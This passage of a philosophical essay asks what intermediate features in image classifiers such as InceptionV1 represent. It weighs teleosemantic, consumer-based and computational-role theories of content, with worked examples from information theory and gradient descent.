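Balthazar points out that a capacity for constancy is not enough. Suppose a species has this capacity, but its ancestors lived in such uniform light that each object always caused the same type of image. The image was then present at every success, as was the object, so the argument for the object fails. The same could happen in training. If every photograph in a training set had a sharp subject against a blurred background, a frequency contrast would accompany every boundary the network learned from. A unit in that network might be able to find boundaries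 in other ways, but that capacity would have played no part in its training.

### Garson's objections and Dretske's alternative

In *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, Justin Garson raises three objections to Schulte and defends Dretske's 1986 account, on which a state represents what it has the function of indicating. Dretske had earlier explained representation in terms of information alone.

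The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Dretske's example of a bacterium that lives on the ocean floor and dies if it meets too much oxygen. Tiny magnets inside it align with the earth's magnetic field and lead it down into sediment that contains little oxygen. If a bar magnet is held nearby, the bacterium swims up and dies. This could be described as an error about oxygen, or as a correct response to the local magnetic field that happened to be fatal. The bacterium's evolutionary history supports both descriptions, because the magnets helped bacteria find safe sediment by indicating the field. Dretske concluded that a creature with only one way of detecting something has no determinate distal content. Much the same applies to a high-low frequency detector, because frequency contrast is its only sign of a boundary.

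An animal with two ways of detecting the same thing is different. Suppose the sight of a snake and the sound of a snake each suffice to produce a state R. R is no more about the sight than about the sound, so the snake seems to be the only choice that isn't arbitrary. Garson's first objection is that constancy is just one way to map many stimuli to one state. Schulte's argument for constancy supports Dretske's broader condition equally well, so Schulte needs a separate argument for requiring constancy. Schulte could reply that he is discussing only perception, whereas Dretske's condition also covers states that combine several senses. Garson anticipates this reply and prefers the more general theory.

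His second objection is that the naturalness condition gives the right answer but is ad hoc. Dretske had another way to exclude "this sight or that sound", which relies on some animals' ability to learn new signs. A kangaroo rat that recognises rattlesnakes by sight and sound may later learn to recognise them by smell, so no fixed list of stimuli describes what R responds to throughout its life. Garson adds that even at one moment the list is not the content, because the species' mechanism has the function of responding to whatever stimuli learning recruits, rather than to that particular list.

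Garson's third objection is that the immediacy condition solves a different problem from choosing between "red" and "rich in potassium". Once we agree that the toad's state is about the insect, that choice is between two properties of the insect, which makes it a vertical problem. He recommends adding Dretske's solution to Neander's theory.

The appeal to learning has its own difficulties. The philosopher Barry Loewer objected that learning ends at death, when the list of stimuli an animal has learned to use is complete. Dretske's condition also seems to deny determinate content to inborn perceptual systems, and by 1988 he no longer required learning for a state to have content. Schulte (2022), in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, replies that Garson's criticisms miss their target and that the alternative has two basic faults, "the empirical problem" and "the problem of changing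 response functions". Both problems are real. How many perceptual systems can keep adding new signs is an empirical question, and if learning changes what a system has the function of responding to, an appeal to one unchanging content needs more support.

Loewer's objection is especially strong against a classifier, because engineers normally fix its weights before using it, and each unit then fires at a fixed set of images. One could answer that further training might add new signs, or that gradient descent added them during the original training. But the rat itself can learn, whereas a finished classifier doesn't contain the program that trained it.

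### Constancy by way of a proximal stand-in

Balthazar's more general objection depends on how constancy mechanisms work. For example, a viewer's field of view might contain only two surfaces, a white one that reflects all the light it receives and a grey one that reflects half. In light of intensity 6, they send intensities of 6 and 3 to the eye. If the light dims to 3, those values fall to 3 and 1.5. A visual system that relied on the absolute values would now register the white surface as grey.

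An early hypothesis is that vision avoids this by treating the region with the highest intensity as white and scaling the others accordingly. The white surface reflects the most light in both conditions, so it still looks white. The rule fails when the lighting is uneven. If the white surface receives light of intensity 3 and the grey one receives 9, they reflect 3 and 4.5, and the grey surface looks white.

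The mechanism therefore achieves constancy by using a proxy for whiteness. The absolute intensity of the light from the white surface differed between the two successful cases, but in both it was the highest in view. Having the highest intensity in view is a property of the incoming light, and it was present at every success, just as whiteness was. By Schulte's own reasoning, the system has the function of responding to that property. Balthazar argues that more realistic models of colour constancy also use some complex property of the stimulation in this way.

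A unit's activation in a feedforward network is a fixed function of the pixels, so there is always a stand-in. Even if the unit responds consistently across changes in lighting or viewpoint, all the images that activate it share at least the property of activating it. This constancy can rule out any simple image pattern as the unit's content, but not every image property, so Schulte's solution depends on naturalness.

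Balthazar thinks naturalness fails too. Being the brightest region is a relational property, but this doesn't make it less natural than a surface's colour, because the physical basis of colour is also relational. An electron absorbs a photon only if the photon's energy matches the gap between the electron's present energy level and a vacant one. Reflectance, a surface's disposition to reflect certain proportions of light, may not be more natural either, because it has many different physical bases and some philosophers count such properties as disjunctive. This part of the argument is less convincing, because other philosophers deny that having many physical bases makes a property unnatural. The argument does show that a defender of distal content needs an account of naturalness that doesn't simply favour objects.

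### Boundary detectors and three cues

The boundary detectors in mixed3b are a better case for distal content than the high-low frequency detectors that feed them. They combine several cues, which resembles what Dretske asked for, since he allowed the cues to come through a single sense. Brains have even more cues to combine. Mély, Kim and colleagues (2016) consider brightness, colour, motion and the difference between the two eyes' images as cues to object boundaries. Entezari and Bair (2019) found units in AlexNet that respond to boundaries defined by a contrast in blur, which they think may help to divide photographs into regions. A unit that relied on that contrast alone would still depend on a single cue, as the bacterium does.

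A small calculation shows how much pooling helps. Extend the single-cue example to three cues, namely a frequency contrast, a colour contrast and an edge. Each is correct with probability 0.9, whether or not there is a boundary, and their errors are independent. The unit gives each cue a weight of 1 and has a constant of −1, so its output is

*a* = max(0, *n* − 1)

where *n* is the number of cues present. The unit is active exactly when at least two of the three cues are present, which makes it a majority vote.

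All three cues are correct with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, and exactly two are correct with probability 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.243. The unit therefore matches the boundary 97.2% of the time. Once the boundary is known, the remaining uncertainty is −0.972 log₂ 0.972 − 0.028 log₂ 0.028 ≈ 0.18 bits, so the unit carries about 0.82 bits about the boundary.

The unit matches any one cue less often, 91% of the time. They match when that cue and at least one of the others are correct (0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891), or when that cue and at least one of the others are wrong (0.1 × 0.19 = 0.019). This rate of agreement gives about 0.56 bits.

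| Condition | Information in the unit's being active or inactive |
|---|---|
| Any single cue | 0.56 bits |
| The boundary | 0.82 bits |
| Any two cues together | 0.82 bits |
| All three cues together | 1 bit |

With only one cue, the feature carried more information about the cue than about the boundary, but with three it carries more about the boundary than about any single cue. The gap grows with the number of cues. With five equally reliable cues, the feature carries about 0.93 bits about the boundary and 0.54 about each cue. Schulte's reasoning gives the same result. Frequency contrast is not the unit's normal cause, because it is absent from one in twelve of the unit's correct firings (0.081 out of 0.972). The same is true of colour and edges.

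A critic can still point to the last row. The three cues together determine the unit's response, so by the data processing argument the boundary can't carry more information about that response than they do. Even two cues carry very slightly more than the boundary, 0.820 bits against 0.816. The property "at least two of the three cues are present" also accompanied every correct firing, so it meets Schulte's requirement as well as the boundary does. It is this unit's version of "highest intensity in view". The assumption of independent errors also raises the boundary's figure. A watermark may well produce an edge, a colour contrast and a frequency contrast at once, and if the three cues always erred together, the unit would carry only 0.53 bits about the boundary, as it did with one cue.

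The choice is therefore between "boundary" and "at least two of these cues". Schulte would choose "boundary", because the alternative is a disjunction of three pairs of cues, and each pair covers many arrangements of pixels. That is plausible, though "object boundary" also covers varied cases, such as a bird against distant leaves, a cup touching a saucer and the rim of a hole.

Dretske's appeal to new signs suggests a more informative test, which is to train the network further on boundaries marked only by shading. If the same unit came to respond to shading as well, the list of three cues would be incomplete, but "boundary" would still fit. If the unit never came to respond to new cues, the list would be the safer label.

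### Whether gradient descent gives features functions

These arguments assume that something gave the unit a function. In a network, the obvious candidate is gradient descent. It works backwards from the output and calculates an error signal for each unit, which is the rate at which the network's error would rise if the unit's total input rose. Write δ for a unit's error signal, δ₁ to δₘ for those of the later units it feeds, and *v*₁ to *v*ₘ for the weights of those connections. If the unit is active,

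δ = *v*₁δ₁ + *v*₂δ₂ + … + *v*ₘδₘ

and if it is inactive, δ = 0. The weight *w*ᵢ that the unit gives to an earlier unit with activation *x*ᵢ then changes by

Δ*w*ᵢ = −η δ *x*ᵢ

where η is a small positive number, the learning rate. A convolutional network uses the same weights at every position, so the program adds up the changes across positions. At the output, with the usual measure of error, a category's error signal is the probability that the network gave it, minus 1 if that category is correct.

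Suppose a boundary detector fires at a watermark and feeds two later units with weights of 0.5 and −0.2, whose error signals are 0.4 and 0.1. The detector's own error signal is 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.18. Because this is positive, a weaker response would have reduced the network's error. With a learning rate of 0.01, the weight from an earlier unit with an activation of 2 falls by 0.01 × 0.18 × 2 = 0.0036, while a weight from an inactive earlier unit stays the same.

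A common objection is that training optimises the network as a whole, not its individual parts. A classifier could recognise horses perfectly with units that each respond to a mixture of things, such as horses, cows at night, submarines and the back legs of tarantulas, as long as the mixtures differ and later layers combine them correctly. Training therefore doesn't require any single unit to respond to only one kind of thing.

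The objection is mistaken if it means that training puts no pressure on individual parts. Every weight receives its own correction, calculated from what its unit contributed to the error. Natural selection acts less directly, through the survival and reproduction of whole animals, yet hearts have functions. But the objection is right that training pushes a unit to reduce the error at the output, given what all the other units are doing at that point in training, rather than to detect boundaries. If watermarks were more common in photographs of one category, firing at them could reduce the error, and training would preserve the response. If the network already gave the correct category a probability of 0.99, every error signal at the output would be tiny, and a false alarm in mixed3b would normally go almost uncorrected.

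The philosopher Tyler Burge makes a similar point against teleosemantics in general. According to Adams and Maher's *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, Burge argues that performing a function and representing accurately are different kinds of success, because a fast but inaccurate sensory system can be better for survival than a slow but accurate one. He thinks constancy is what makes a sensory state a representation. Adams and Maher reply that if a simple sensory response is not a representation, neither is a constant one, because the difference between them is too small to make only one of them a representation.

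It is also unclear whether gradient descent is a form of selection. Garson's *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* defines a trait's function as the activity that contributed to its bearer's differential reproduction or retention within a population. Retention is enough, so synapses that compete within one brain can acquire functions without reproducing. Gradient descent doesn't obviously meet even this looser condition, because it normally adjusts the weights of a single network rather than discarding rival versions of the boundary detector.

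The rivals might be among the random units that exist before training, some of which could already be useful. The lottery ticket hypothesis similarly holds that a large random network contains small parts that training picks out and strengthens. In the forum discussion *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, one contributor doubts that a random network contains anything as specific as a dog detector, because there are vastly more possible circuits than any network could contain. On this view, gradient descent mostly builds detectors rather than choosing among existing ones. Simple edge detectors might be an exception, since a small patch of weights can be arranged in far fewer ways.

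Other theories of function do not require a population. Larry Wright proposed in the 1970s that the function of X is Z if Z is a result of X's being there and X is there because it does Z. Weights seem to fit this definition. The boundary detector has a strong connection to fine-texture units because, at earlier steps, strengthening that connection reduced the error. Computing the gradient even compares the present weights with slightly different ones, though only by calculation. But Wright's definition is too broad. A man who grips an electrified pole may be unable to let go because of the current, and the definition then implies that the function of his grip is to let current through him. Wright later added that the result must be beneficial in a suitable sense. For a network, lower error is the natural candidate for the benefit, but it is a benefit only by a standard that people chose.

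The philosopher Ruth Millikan also allows a mechanism to pass functions on to its products. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, argues that critics have misunderstood this part of Millikan's theory, and that it can give functions to traits that first appear during one animal's life. A trained feature might similarly inherit a function from the training procedure, which engineers designed to produce good classifiers. This would be circular in a theory meant to explain how representation arises at all, because engineers' intentions already represent things. The circularity matters less to someone who only wants to label features and will rely on the purposes of the people who built the network.

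The part that has the function can be a direction in a layer's activations rather than a single unit. Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the first five layers of InceptionV1. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a long list. For mixed3b, the list had eight times as many directions as the layer had units. Some units that made no sense individually contributed to directions that could be interpreted. Directions also have error signals. If a direction contributes *d*ⱼ to unit *j*, its error signal is the sum of each *d*ⱼ multiplied by the error signal for unit *j*'s activation. Training therefore puts pressure on directions as well as units, although it changes only the weights.

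Even if gradient descent gives a boundary detector a function, the detector's history doesn't always determine whether a firing is correct or mistaken. If no one's ancestors ever met a cow at night, selection could not have acted against a horse detector that responded to one. Likewise, if the training photographs never included a scanned page, no update could have corrected the boundary detector for firing at the edge of a block of print. We also can't call that firing an error on the grounds that only boundaries explain why the detector exists. On the training photographs, the cues made the detector fire every time it helped, so "at least two cues present" would explain its survival as well as "boundary" does.

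Another proposal is that a firing is a mistake if further training would discourage it. Researchers can test this by giving the network the scanned page with its correct category and calculating the detector's error signal. However, the result depends heavily on the rest of the network. In the watermark example, reversing the signs of the two outgoing weights changes the detector's signal from 0.18 to −0.18, so training would then strengthen the same response to the same image. The detector's inputs and incoming weights stay the same, and only the effect of its activation on later units changes.

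## The view that a feature represents what later layers use it for

Two units that respond to the same images can have quite different effects on later layers. Consumer-based theories of content start from those effects. They distinguish a state's producer, the mechanism that generates it, from its consumer, the mechanism that acts on it, and hold that the state represents whatever must be true for the consumer's response to succeed. The philosophers Ruth Millikan and David Papineau both published versions of this idea in 1984.

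### Alarm calls and the conditions for success

Vervet monkeys in Kenya run into trees when they hear the alarm call for leopards, look up when they hear the call for eagles, and look down when they hear the call for snakes. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau (2016) treats the calling monkey as the producer and the listening monkeys as the consumers. Looking up helps a monkey survive if an eagle is attacking, so the call that prompts it represents an eagle. More generally, if a consumer whose biological purpose is to achieve an end E responds to a state R with behaviour B, then R represents the condition under which B will bring about E.

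How often C holds doesn't affect the content. Papineau imagines monkeys so cautious that clouds and aeroplanes cause the vast majority of their eagle calls. If a glance upwards takes 1 unit of effort and escaping an eagle is worth 100 units, the habit is worthwhile even when only one call in fifty is right, since the average gain is 100/50 − 1 = 1. All of the benefit comes from the times when there was an eagle, so the call still represents an eagle, and the other forty-nine calls in fifty are errors. On the indication view, so many false alarms would be a reason to change the label.

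The account also seems to imply that features can represent things in the scene, not just patterns in the image. An eagle-shaped patch of light on the caller's retina is a nearer cause of the call than the eagle is, but looking up is useful only if there is an eagle, not if a paper kite casts exactly the same image. Similarly, snapping at a strip of cardboard doesn't feed the toad, so on this view the toad's prey-detecting cells represent food, not just something small and elongated that moves lengthwise.

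Papineau extends the account to states inside a single animal, which the visual system produces and the motor system consumes. A feature in the middle of a classifier has a different sort of consumer. High-low frequency detectors feed units in mixed3b, each of which only outputs a number in response, and it isn't obvious what would count as success for such a unit.

Papineau's answer relies on the specific functions of parts. The heart's specific function is to pump blood, and it does this even if the lungs fail to oxygenate it. Similarly, an edge detector in the visual system may feed a mechanism whose specific function is to represent whole objects. The detector represents edges because that mechanism responds to its output in ways that are appropriate when edges are present. The object mechanism's output gets its content from the mechanisms that use it, and so on. This sequence ends in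 behaviour in an animal, where the behaviour can succeed or fail, but in a list of probabilities in a classifier.

Papineau also separates a state's own success from the success of the whole system. A thirsty monkey may set off for a stream that has dried up and happen to find a pool on the way, but its belief about the stream is still false. Similarly, if a boundary detector fires at a watermark and the network still outputs the right category, the firing could still be an error. This answer applies only when the network succeeds by luck. If watermarks regularly accompany one category and later layers use the detector's response to recognise that category, then "boundary" leaves out part of what those layers use the detector for.

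### Cao's conditions on a receiver

Rosa Cao argued in 2012 that parts of a brain make poor consumers, or "receivers", of signals. On her account, a receiver must be competent, meaning able to act on a signal in ways that bring it rewards from its environment. It must also be flexible, meaning able to respond to the same signal in more than one way.

In *Teleosemantic Modeling of Cognitive Representations*, Artiga quotes Cao's remark that a neuron's world "consists entirely of more neurons and the supporting cells around them". The neuron itself never acts on anything outside the body, although it does receive rewards of a kind. After a burst of activity, neighbouring cells supply it with more lactate, which it uses as fuel. A group of neurons that performs its task well may help all its members to survive, and an animal that reproduces passes on the capacity to grow similar neurons.

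Cao concludes that a receiver of this sort gets very little content. She suggests that the signal would represent something like "I'm active!", in a passage that Hutto and Myin quote with approval in *Evolving Enactivism*. She compares the neuron to the man in John Searle's Chinese Room, who follows rules for manipulating Chinese characters without understanding them. Only the whole organism is fully competent. Larger groups of neurons in sensory areas have the same limitation as the single neuron, because most of them can alter activity elsewhere in the brain but can't move muscles.

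The argument applies even more strongly to a boundary unit in mixed3b. The unit has no needs that a reward could meet. The nearest equivalent to a reward is the correction that a separate program makes to its weights during training. The unit's response to a frequency detector is flexible only in that it depends on the other inputs. In the three-cue example, a frequency contrast has no effect without a second cue. The same inputs always produce the same output, and the weights are fixed after training. By Cao's standard, the frequency detector would at most represent activity inside the network.

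Treating the whole network as the receiver helps less than treating a whole animal as the receiver, because a trained classifier is no better off when its answers are correct. The person who uses it to sort photographs is better off, so perhaps only the person and the network together would count as a competent receiver.

Artiga replies that competence and flexibility are requirements of Cao's version of the theory. On the version he defends, a state is a representation if it lies between a sender and a receiver with suitable functions, and neither has to be an agent. The sender's function is to produce the state when a certain condition holds, and the receiver's is to respond to it in a certain way.

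Requiring every receiver to be competent seems too strict. A clerk who relays coded reports of ship movements may be unable to read them or do anything about the ships, but the reports are still about ships because of how people at each end of the line use them. Those people already have thoughts about ships, so the example can't show where content originally comes from. But it suggests looking at the whole arrangement rather than the nearest receiver.

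### Shea's unmediated explanatory information

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, does this by dropping the requirement for a consumer. In a system with many layers and connections, it is hard to find one mechanism that acts on each state. Shea instead looks for the correlations that explain how the whole system performs its task. The theory depends on three terms:

- A **task function** is an output that a system produces robustly, across a range of inputs and conditions, and that evolution, learning or the organism's survival has stabilised. An output that a designer intended can also qualify.
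- A state F carries **exploitable correlational information** about a condition G if F raises or lowers the probability of G, so that P(G | F) ≠ P(G), for the same underlying reason throughout some region. The number of rings in a tree carries such information about its age.
- **Unmediated explanatory information** is the exploitable correlational information that helps to explain, without the aid of a further correlation, how the system's internal processing performs its task functions.

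For Shea, a component represents a condition if it carries unmediated explanatory information about that condition. He illustrates "unmediated" with cells in a frog's retina that respond to little black things. The cells' correlation with little black things helps explain how frogs feed themselves only if we add that these things are often nutritious. Their correlation with nutritious flying objects helps explain it without that addition, so the cells represent nutritious flying objects.

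The explanation must also fit the system's internal organisation. In ALCOVE, a small network that sorts objects into two categories, the input units respond to features such as size and brightness, the middle units to particular objects, and the output units to categories. Shea takes the middle units to represent particular objects, even though an active middle unit also raises the probability that the object belongs to a given category. If the middle and output units both represented categories, the explanation would leave out the step in which the network identifies the object.

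These two considerations support different answers about what a high-low frequency detector represents. Frequency contrast seems to help the classifier only because it correlates with boundaries, much as little black things help frogs only because they are often food. That favours "boundary" as the detector's content. However, the boundary units are one layer later, and they combine frequency contrast with colour and edges. If we said the detectors already represented boundaries, our explanation would leave out this combining step, as it would in ALCOVE.

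The label "a detailed surface in focus beside one that is smooth or out of focus" might satisfy both considerations. It describes the scene and the camera rather than the pixels, and it is distinct from an object boundary. Shea makes a similar choice for JIM, a network with a layer that detects simple three-dimensional shapes. He takes that layer to represent properties of the objects themselves, not the regular ways objects affect the network's inputs.

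Shea also offers a fallible test. Hold everything else fixed, strengthen or weaken one correlation, and see how much the system's performance changes. The three-cue boundary unit gives a simple version of the test, if we treat its accuracy as the performance that matters. Let *p* be the probability that the frequency detector is right about the boundary, while the colour and edge detectors are each right with probability 0.9. The unit takes a majority vote, so it is right when both of the others are right (0.81), or when just one of them is right (0.18) and the frequency detector agrees with it:

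P(unit is right) = 0.81 + 0.18*p*

With *p* = 0.9, this gives the earlier figure of 97.2%. If the frequency detector followed boundaries perfectly, the figure would rise to 99%. If random noise reversed the detector's output at one position in ten, *p* would be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the unit would be right 95.8% of the time. The detector's correlation with frequency contrast is already perfect, so it cannot be strengthened. Weakening it lowers the unit's accuracy only by making the detector a worse guide to boundaries. The test therefore favours "boundary" over the image pattern.

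It also counts against reading the detector as evidence for a category. If the frequency detector fired only for hummingbirds, the boundary unit would perform worse on photographs of anything else. Shea makes the same point about ALCOVE's input units, which respond to objects in more than one category.

The result may not carry over to the real network, where many of the units that the detectors feed do not help find boundaries. Some of these units may use frequency contrast itself, and they might work less well if the detectors ignored dense print. A researcher could check by replacing the detectors' activations with hand-drawn boundaries and counting how many photographs the network then classifies correctly.

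The choice of task matters at least as much. Shea supposes that ALCOVE puts each object into one of two boxes, because this gives the network a clear task function. He notes that his theory tends to assign distal contents because it explains distal results. InceptionV1, by contrast, produces probabilities, which are compared with a label during training, and does not act on birds or microphones.

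### Artiga's signalling games

Artiga rejects Cao's conditions but agrees that the isolation of most brain states is a problem for a sender-receiver theory. He adds that neurons have many senders and receivers at once, and that signals also travel backwards. A feedforward classifier has all of these complications except backward signals.

He proposes to deal with all of them using evolutionary game theory. In the simplest game, only the sender can observe which of two states the world is in, and only the receiver can act. Both score 1 if the action suits the state and 0 if it doesn't. Strategies that score well become more common in the next generation. When the two states are equally likely, almost any starting population ends up with a reliable code. The signals then have the features that Artiga's theory requires, because selection has given the sender the function of signalling a state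 and the receiver the function of acting on the signal.

Skyrms has studied signaling games with two senders, each of which observes only part of the situation. Suppose a receiver must choose among "dog", "lizard", "teddy bear" and "rubber lizard". One sender can distinguish animals from toys, and the other can distinguish furry things from smooth ones. Neither signal is enough to identify the category, but the two together are. The animal signal has the function of occurring when there is a dog or a lizard, even though it never determines the receiver's choice by itself. This is a reasonable model for features that contribute to many outputs.

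The game is a closer model of a middle layer if a relay is added between the sender and the receiver. The relay receives the sender's signal and sends its own signal to the receiver, which then acts. The relay neither observes the world nor acts on it, but its strategy succeeds only when the receiver's action suits the state of the world. If the sender signalled "dog" when there was no dog, everyone would score 0 even though the relay had responded normally to the sender. The relay's signal can therefore be about dogs rather than about the sender's signal.

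This works because whoever sets up the game chooses the states of the world and makes the scores depend on them. To apply the game to a classifier, we would have to decide whether those states are the objects in the scene or the labels people gave the photographs.

We would also have to decide how much of the network is the receiver. Artiga argues that such choices need not be arbitrary, because neuroscientists already use evidence to make them. For example, some think the brain's occipital face area is an early stage that passes its output to the fusiform face area. Others object that some patients with damage to the occipital area can still recognise that something is a face. In an artificial network, we know the wiring exactly, but it doesn't settle whether the receiver of a frequency detector's output is one boundary unit, the whole of mixed3b or all the later layers. If the receiver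 is all the later layers, success means classifying the image correctly.

### Buckner's forward-looking theory and frozen weights

A theory can also identify errors by what later learning would correct. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, proposes that a representation's content is whatever a predictive learning system reliably tends to make it carry better information about over time. The system compares its predictions with what happens and revises its representations when the predictions fail. Buckner notes that experts can keep improving for decades, so it is unrealistic to suppose that learning ends once it has fixed a representation's content.

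The theory has an attractive answer to the problem that proximal stand-ins pose for Schulte's account. Suppose a feature relies at first on frequency contrast alone, then learns to take a majority vote of three cues, and then of five. As before, each cue is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent.

| What the feature carries information about | One cue | Three cues | Five cues |
|---|---|---|---|
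| Frequency contrast | 1 bit | 0.56 bits | 0.54 bits |
| At least two of the first three cues | 0.56 bits | 1 bit | 0.84 bits |
| The boundary | 0.53 bits | 0.82 bits | 0.93 bits |

At any given time, some combination of cues predicts the feature perfectly, and therefore better than the boundary does. But only the feature's information about the boundary increases at both steps. If learning kept adding cues, each combination would in turn stop being the best predictor.

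Loewer's objection to Dretske applies here too, because in a network with frozen weights the last combination of cues to prevail is never replaced. If training resumed, the result would depend on the new data. Photographs might make the feature a better guide to boundaries, while scanned documents might turn it into a detector of printed text. Buckner grounds content in the most likely stable future, but for most features in a finished classifier that future includes no learning. On his view, two identical copies of a network would differ in content if an engineer planned to keep training only one of them.

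Shea objects more generally to forward-looking accounts of function, on the grounds that what will prove useful is too open-ended and that a future benefit can't explain why a system produces its present output. The objection is weaker against Buckner, whose theory relies on an agent's present ability to detect and correct its mistakes. An image classifier has no such ability, because the labels that reveal its mistakes come from people.

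However, Buckner's theory assigns contents at the level of the whole agent, and Buckner did not design it for middle-layer features. Buckner thinks modest, appearance-like contents are most promising for simple components such as edge-detecting cells. A high-low frequency detector would presumably count as a simple component too.

### Word embeddings and category labels

The philosopher Fintan Mallory applied teleosemantics to Word2Vec, a 2013 program that represents each word by a list of numbers called an embedding. Words with similar meanings seem to get similar embeddings, although the individual numbers are hard to interpret. According to the Umeå University abstract, Mallory chose Word2Vec as a simple starting point for studying neural language models. The case also raises the question of whether an artefact's function depends on its makers' intentions.

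In one version of Word2Vec, the program learns to predict which words occur near a given word. If **v** is the embedding of the given word *w*, and **u**₁, **u**₂ and so on are the lists of numbers that the output layer uses for possible neighbours, the probability it assigns to neighbour *c* is

P(*c* | *w*) = exp(**u**꜀ · **v**) / Σₖ exp(**u**ₖ · **v**)

where the dot means that the program multiplies matching numbers and adds the results. The output layer is the embedding's consumer. It succeeds when the words to which it gives high probabilities do occur nearby. On a consumer-based account, the embedding of "dog" therefore represents something like "words such as 'leash' and 'vet' tend to occur near this one". Dogs help to explain why people write those words together, but the prediction succeeds or fails by the words alone.

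By the same reasoning, a classifier's outputs seem to represent facts about labels. Training rewards a high probability for the label that people chose, whether or not it was correct. For instance, hummingbird hawk-moths look very like hummingbirds. If people had labelled these moths "hummingbird" in the training photographs, a network that did the same would have had a lower error than one that labelled them as moths. The "hummingbird" output would then represent "people label photographs like this 'hummingbird'" rather than "this is a hummingbird".

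It doesn't follow that every feature represents labels. A boundary detector contributes to many categories, and by Shea's reasoning its part in the process is different from the output's. But the labels do affect how far the detector's content can reach. The people who sorted the photographs saw only the photographs, so once the image is given, the scene makes no further difference to the label:

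P(label | image, scene) = P(label | image)

The right label for an ImageNet picture depends almost entirely on its pixels, though the candidate pictures came from web searches, and a photographer's caption can contain facts that the picture doesn't show. If a good print of a bird and a real bird yield the same pixels, they should get the same label, so the same output is right for both. For vervets, the right response depends on what is actually there, because an eagle and a kite may cast the same image on the retina, but only the eagle makes it worth looking up.

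That difference undercuts the consumer-based argument for distal content in a classifier. The vervets' call represents something beyond the image because its success depends on something the image leaves open. If a network learns only to match labels, a *pictured* boundary explains its success as well as a real one does. A pictured boundary is an arrangement of pixels in which people would see one object end. This is still a richer content than frequency contrast, since people can see a boundary between two equally sharp objects. DINOv2 learned without labels, but its training compared the outputs for altered versions of the same picture, so its success did not depend on the scene either.

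The designers' intentions could restore a distal content. Shea counts the outputs a system was designed to produce as task functions, and engineers usually want a classifier to recognise birds rather than to predict what people will call them. By that standard, a mislabelled moth is an error in the training data. Shea sets designed functions aside when explaining the origin of content, which avoids the circularity of deriving a feature's function from its engineers' purposes.

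Networks that act may not need this help. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss recent robot-control models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which are trained on images, language and the robot's own movements. They argue that at least some internal states in these models persist because they help the system choose actions that have the right effects in the world. A robot that tries to pick up a photograph of a cup by its handle fails, even if its camera records the same pixels a real cup would produce. When training rewards successful actions, and not just copying recorded movements, a boundary feature could represent the edges of objects for the same reason that the vervets' call represents eagles.

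## The view that content comes from a feature's place in the computation

Computational-role views base a feature's content on its inputs, how its weights combine them, and its effects on later layers. On these views, if a feature's inputs already represent certain things, the feature represents whatever combination of those things it computes. For example, a unit that fires when two line detectors are active and their lines meet would represent a corner. This idea is attractive for interpretability because researchers know a network's wiring exactly and would not have to reconstruct its training history.

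### The car detector

A unit in mixed4c, a layer somewhat past the middle of InceptionV1, responds to cars. Its main inputs are units for windows, car bodies and wheels. The weights from each input form a grid that shows where that input affects the unit. Olah and colleagues found that the unit responds to windows at the top of the grid and wheels at the bottom.

Olah and colleagues call the unit a car detector, though these weights most obviously suggest "windows above wheels". The choice of label affects which responses count as errors. Suppose the unit fires at a cottage with old cartwheels leaning against the wall below its windows, but not at a car lying on its roof. Both responses are correct if the unit represents windows above wheels, but if it represents cars, the first is a false alarm and the second is a miss.

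The car unit's inputs favour the reading "windows above wheels", since its weights make it respond to that arrangement. Any case for "car" has to come from the unit's effect on later layers. The next layer has no pure car unit, and the network spreads the car feature over several units that mostly respond to dogs. Taken one at a time, these connections would suggest that the car unit helps to detect dogs. Olah and colleagues think that this arrangement lets the network use fewer units, and that a later layer can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two seldom appear together. The car unit's contribution to the output is therefore visible only across many units at once.

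If the car-body unit that feeds into the car unit already represents car bodies, then the car unit gets much of its content "car" from that input, and the car-body unit's content still has to be explained. The same is true of the wheel unit. It might represent a round object in the scene or a round arrangement of pixels, and the car unit would inherit either content.

Composition gives a better result for the unit that responds to dog heads in any pose. Over three layers, InceptionV1 has separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads, and the pathways inhibit each other. Later units respond to heads facing either way. "Dog head facing left or dog head facing right" is a disjunction, but both cases are dog heads, so the wiring gives some reason to group them that is missing for "boundary or watermark".

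In practice, researchers have to interpret many units at once. Olah, in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, compares a network to a program that has variables for lines, curves, dogs and so on but leaves out their definitions, and says that we can understand the weights only if we understand the neurons. Using the weights to interpret the neurons need not be circular, because there is other evidence about the neurons. Of the seven arguments that Olah and colleagues give for calling certain units curve detectors, four rely on how the units respond to images and three on the weights. For one of those three, researchers reconstructed the units in *Curve Circuits* (2021). They set the weights of an artificial network by hand, following the method they had found in InceptionV1, and its units responded to drawn curves much as the originals did. The reconstruction is good evidence about how the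 units work, but it doesn't favor reading "curve" as a curved edge in the scene over reading it as a curved arrangement of pixels.

### Causal abstraction and the same-or-different circuit

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a precise account of when a network carries out a simpler procedure. They describe both as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for calculating each variable from others, and an intervention replaces one or more of these rules, for instance by holding a variable at a chosen value. A simple model *H* is a causal abstraction of a detailed system *L* if it correctly predicts the effects of interventions on *L*:

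τ(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*_ω(i))

Here *i* is an intervention on the detailed system, and ω(i) is the matching intervention on the simple model. "Run" means calculating the values of all the variables, and τ converts the detailed system's values into values of the simple model's variables. The equation has to hold for every intervention that ω covers, so it isn't enough for the two systems to give the same outputs without intervention.

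The most common test is an interchange intervention, in which a researcher runs the network on one picture, copies some of the activations, and pastes them into the same places in a run on another picture.

Geiger and colleagues' main example is a task from research on children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of items and has to judge whether both pairs show the same relation, meaning that both match or neither does. A simple circuit for this has seven variables, each of which is 0 or 1:

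- *A*₁, *A*₂, *A*₃ and *A*₄ are the inputs, such as two shapes and two facial expressions.
- *B*₁ is 1 if *A*₁ = *A*₂, and *B*₂ is 1 if *A*₃ = *A*₄.
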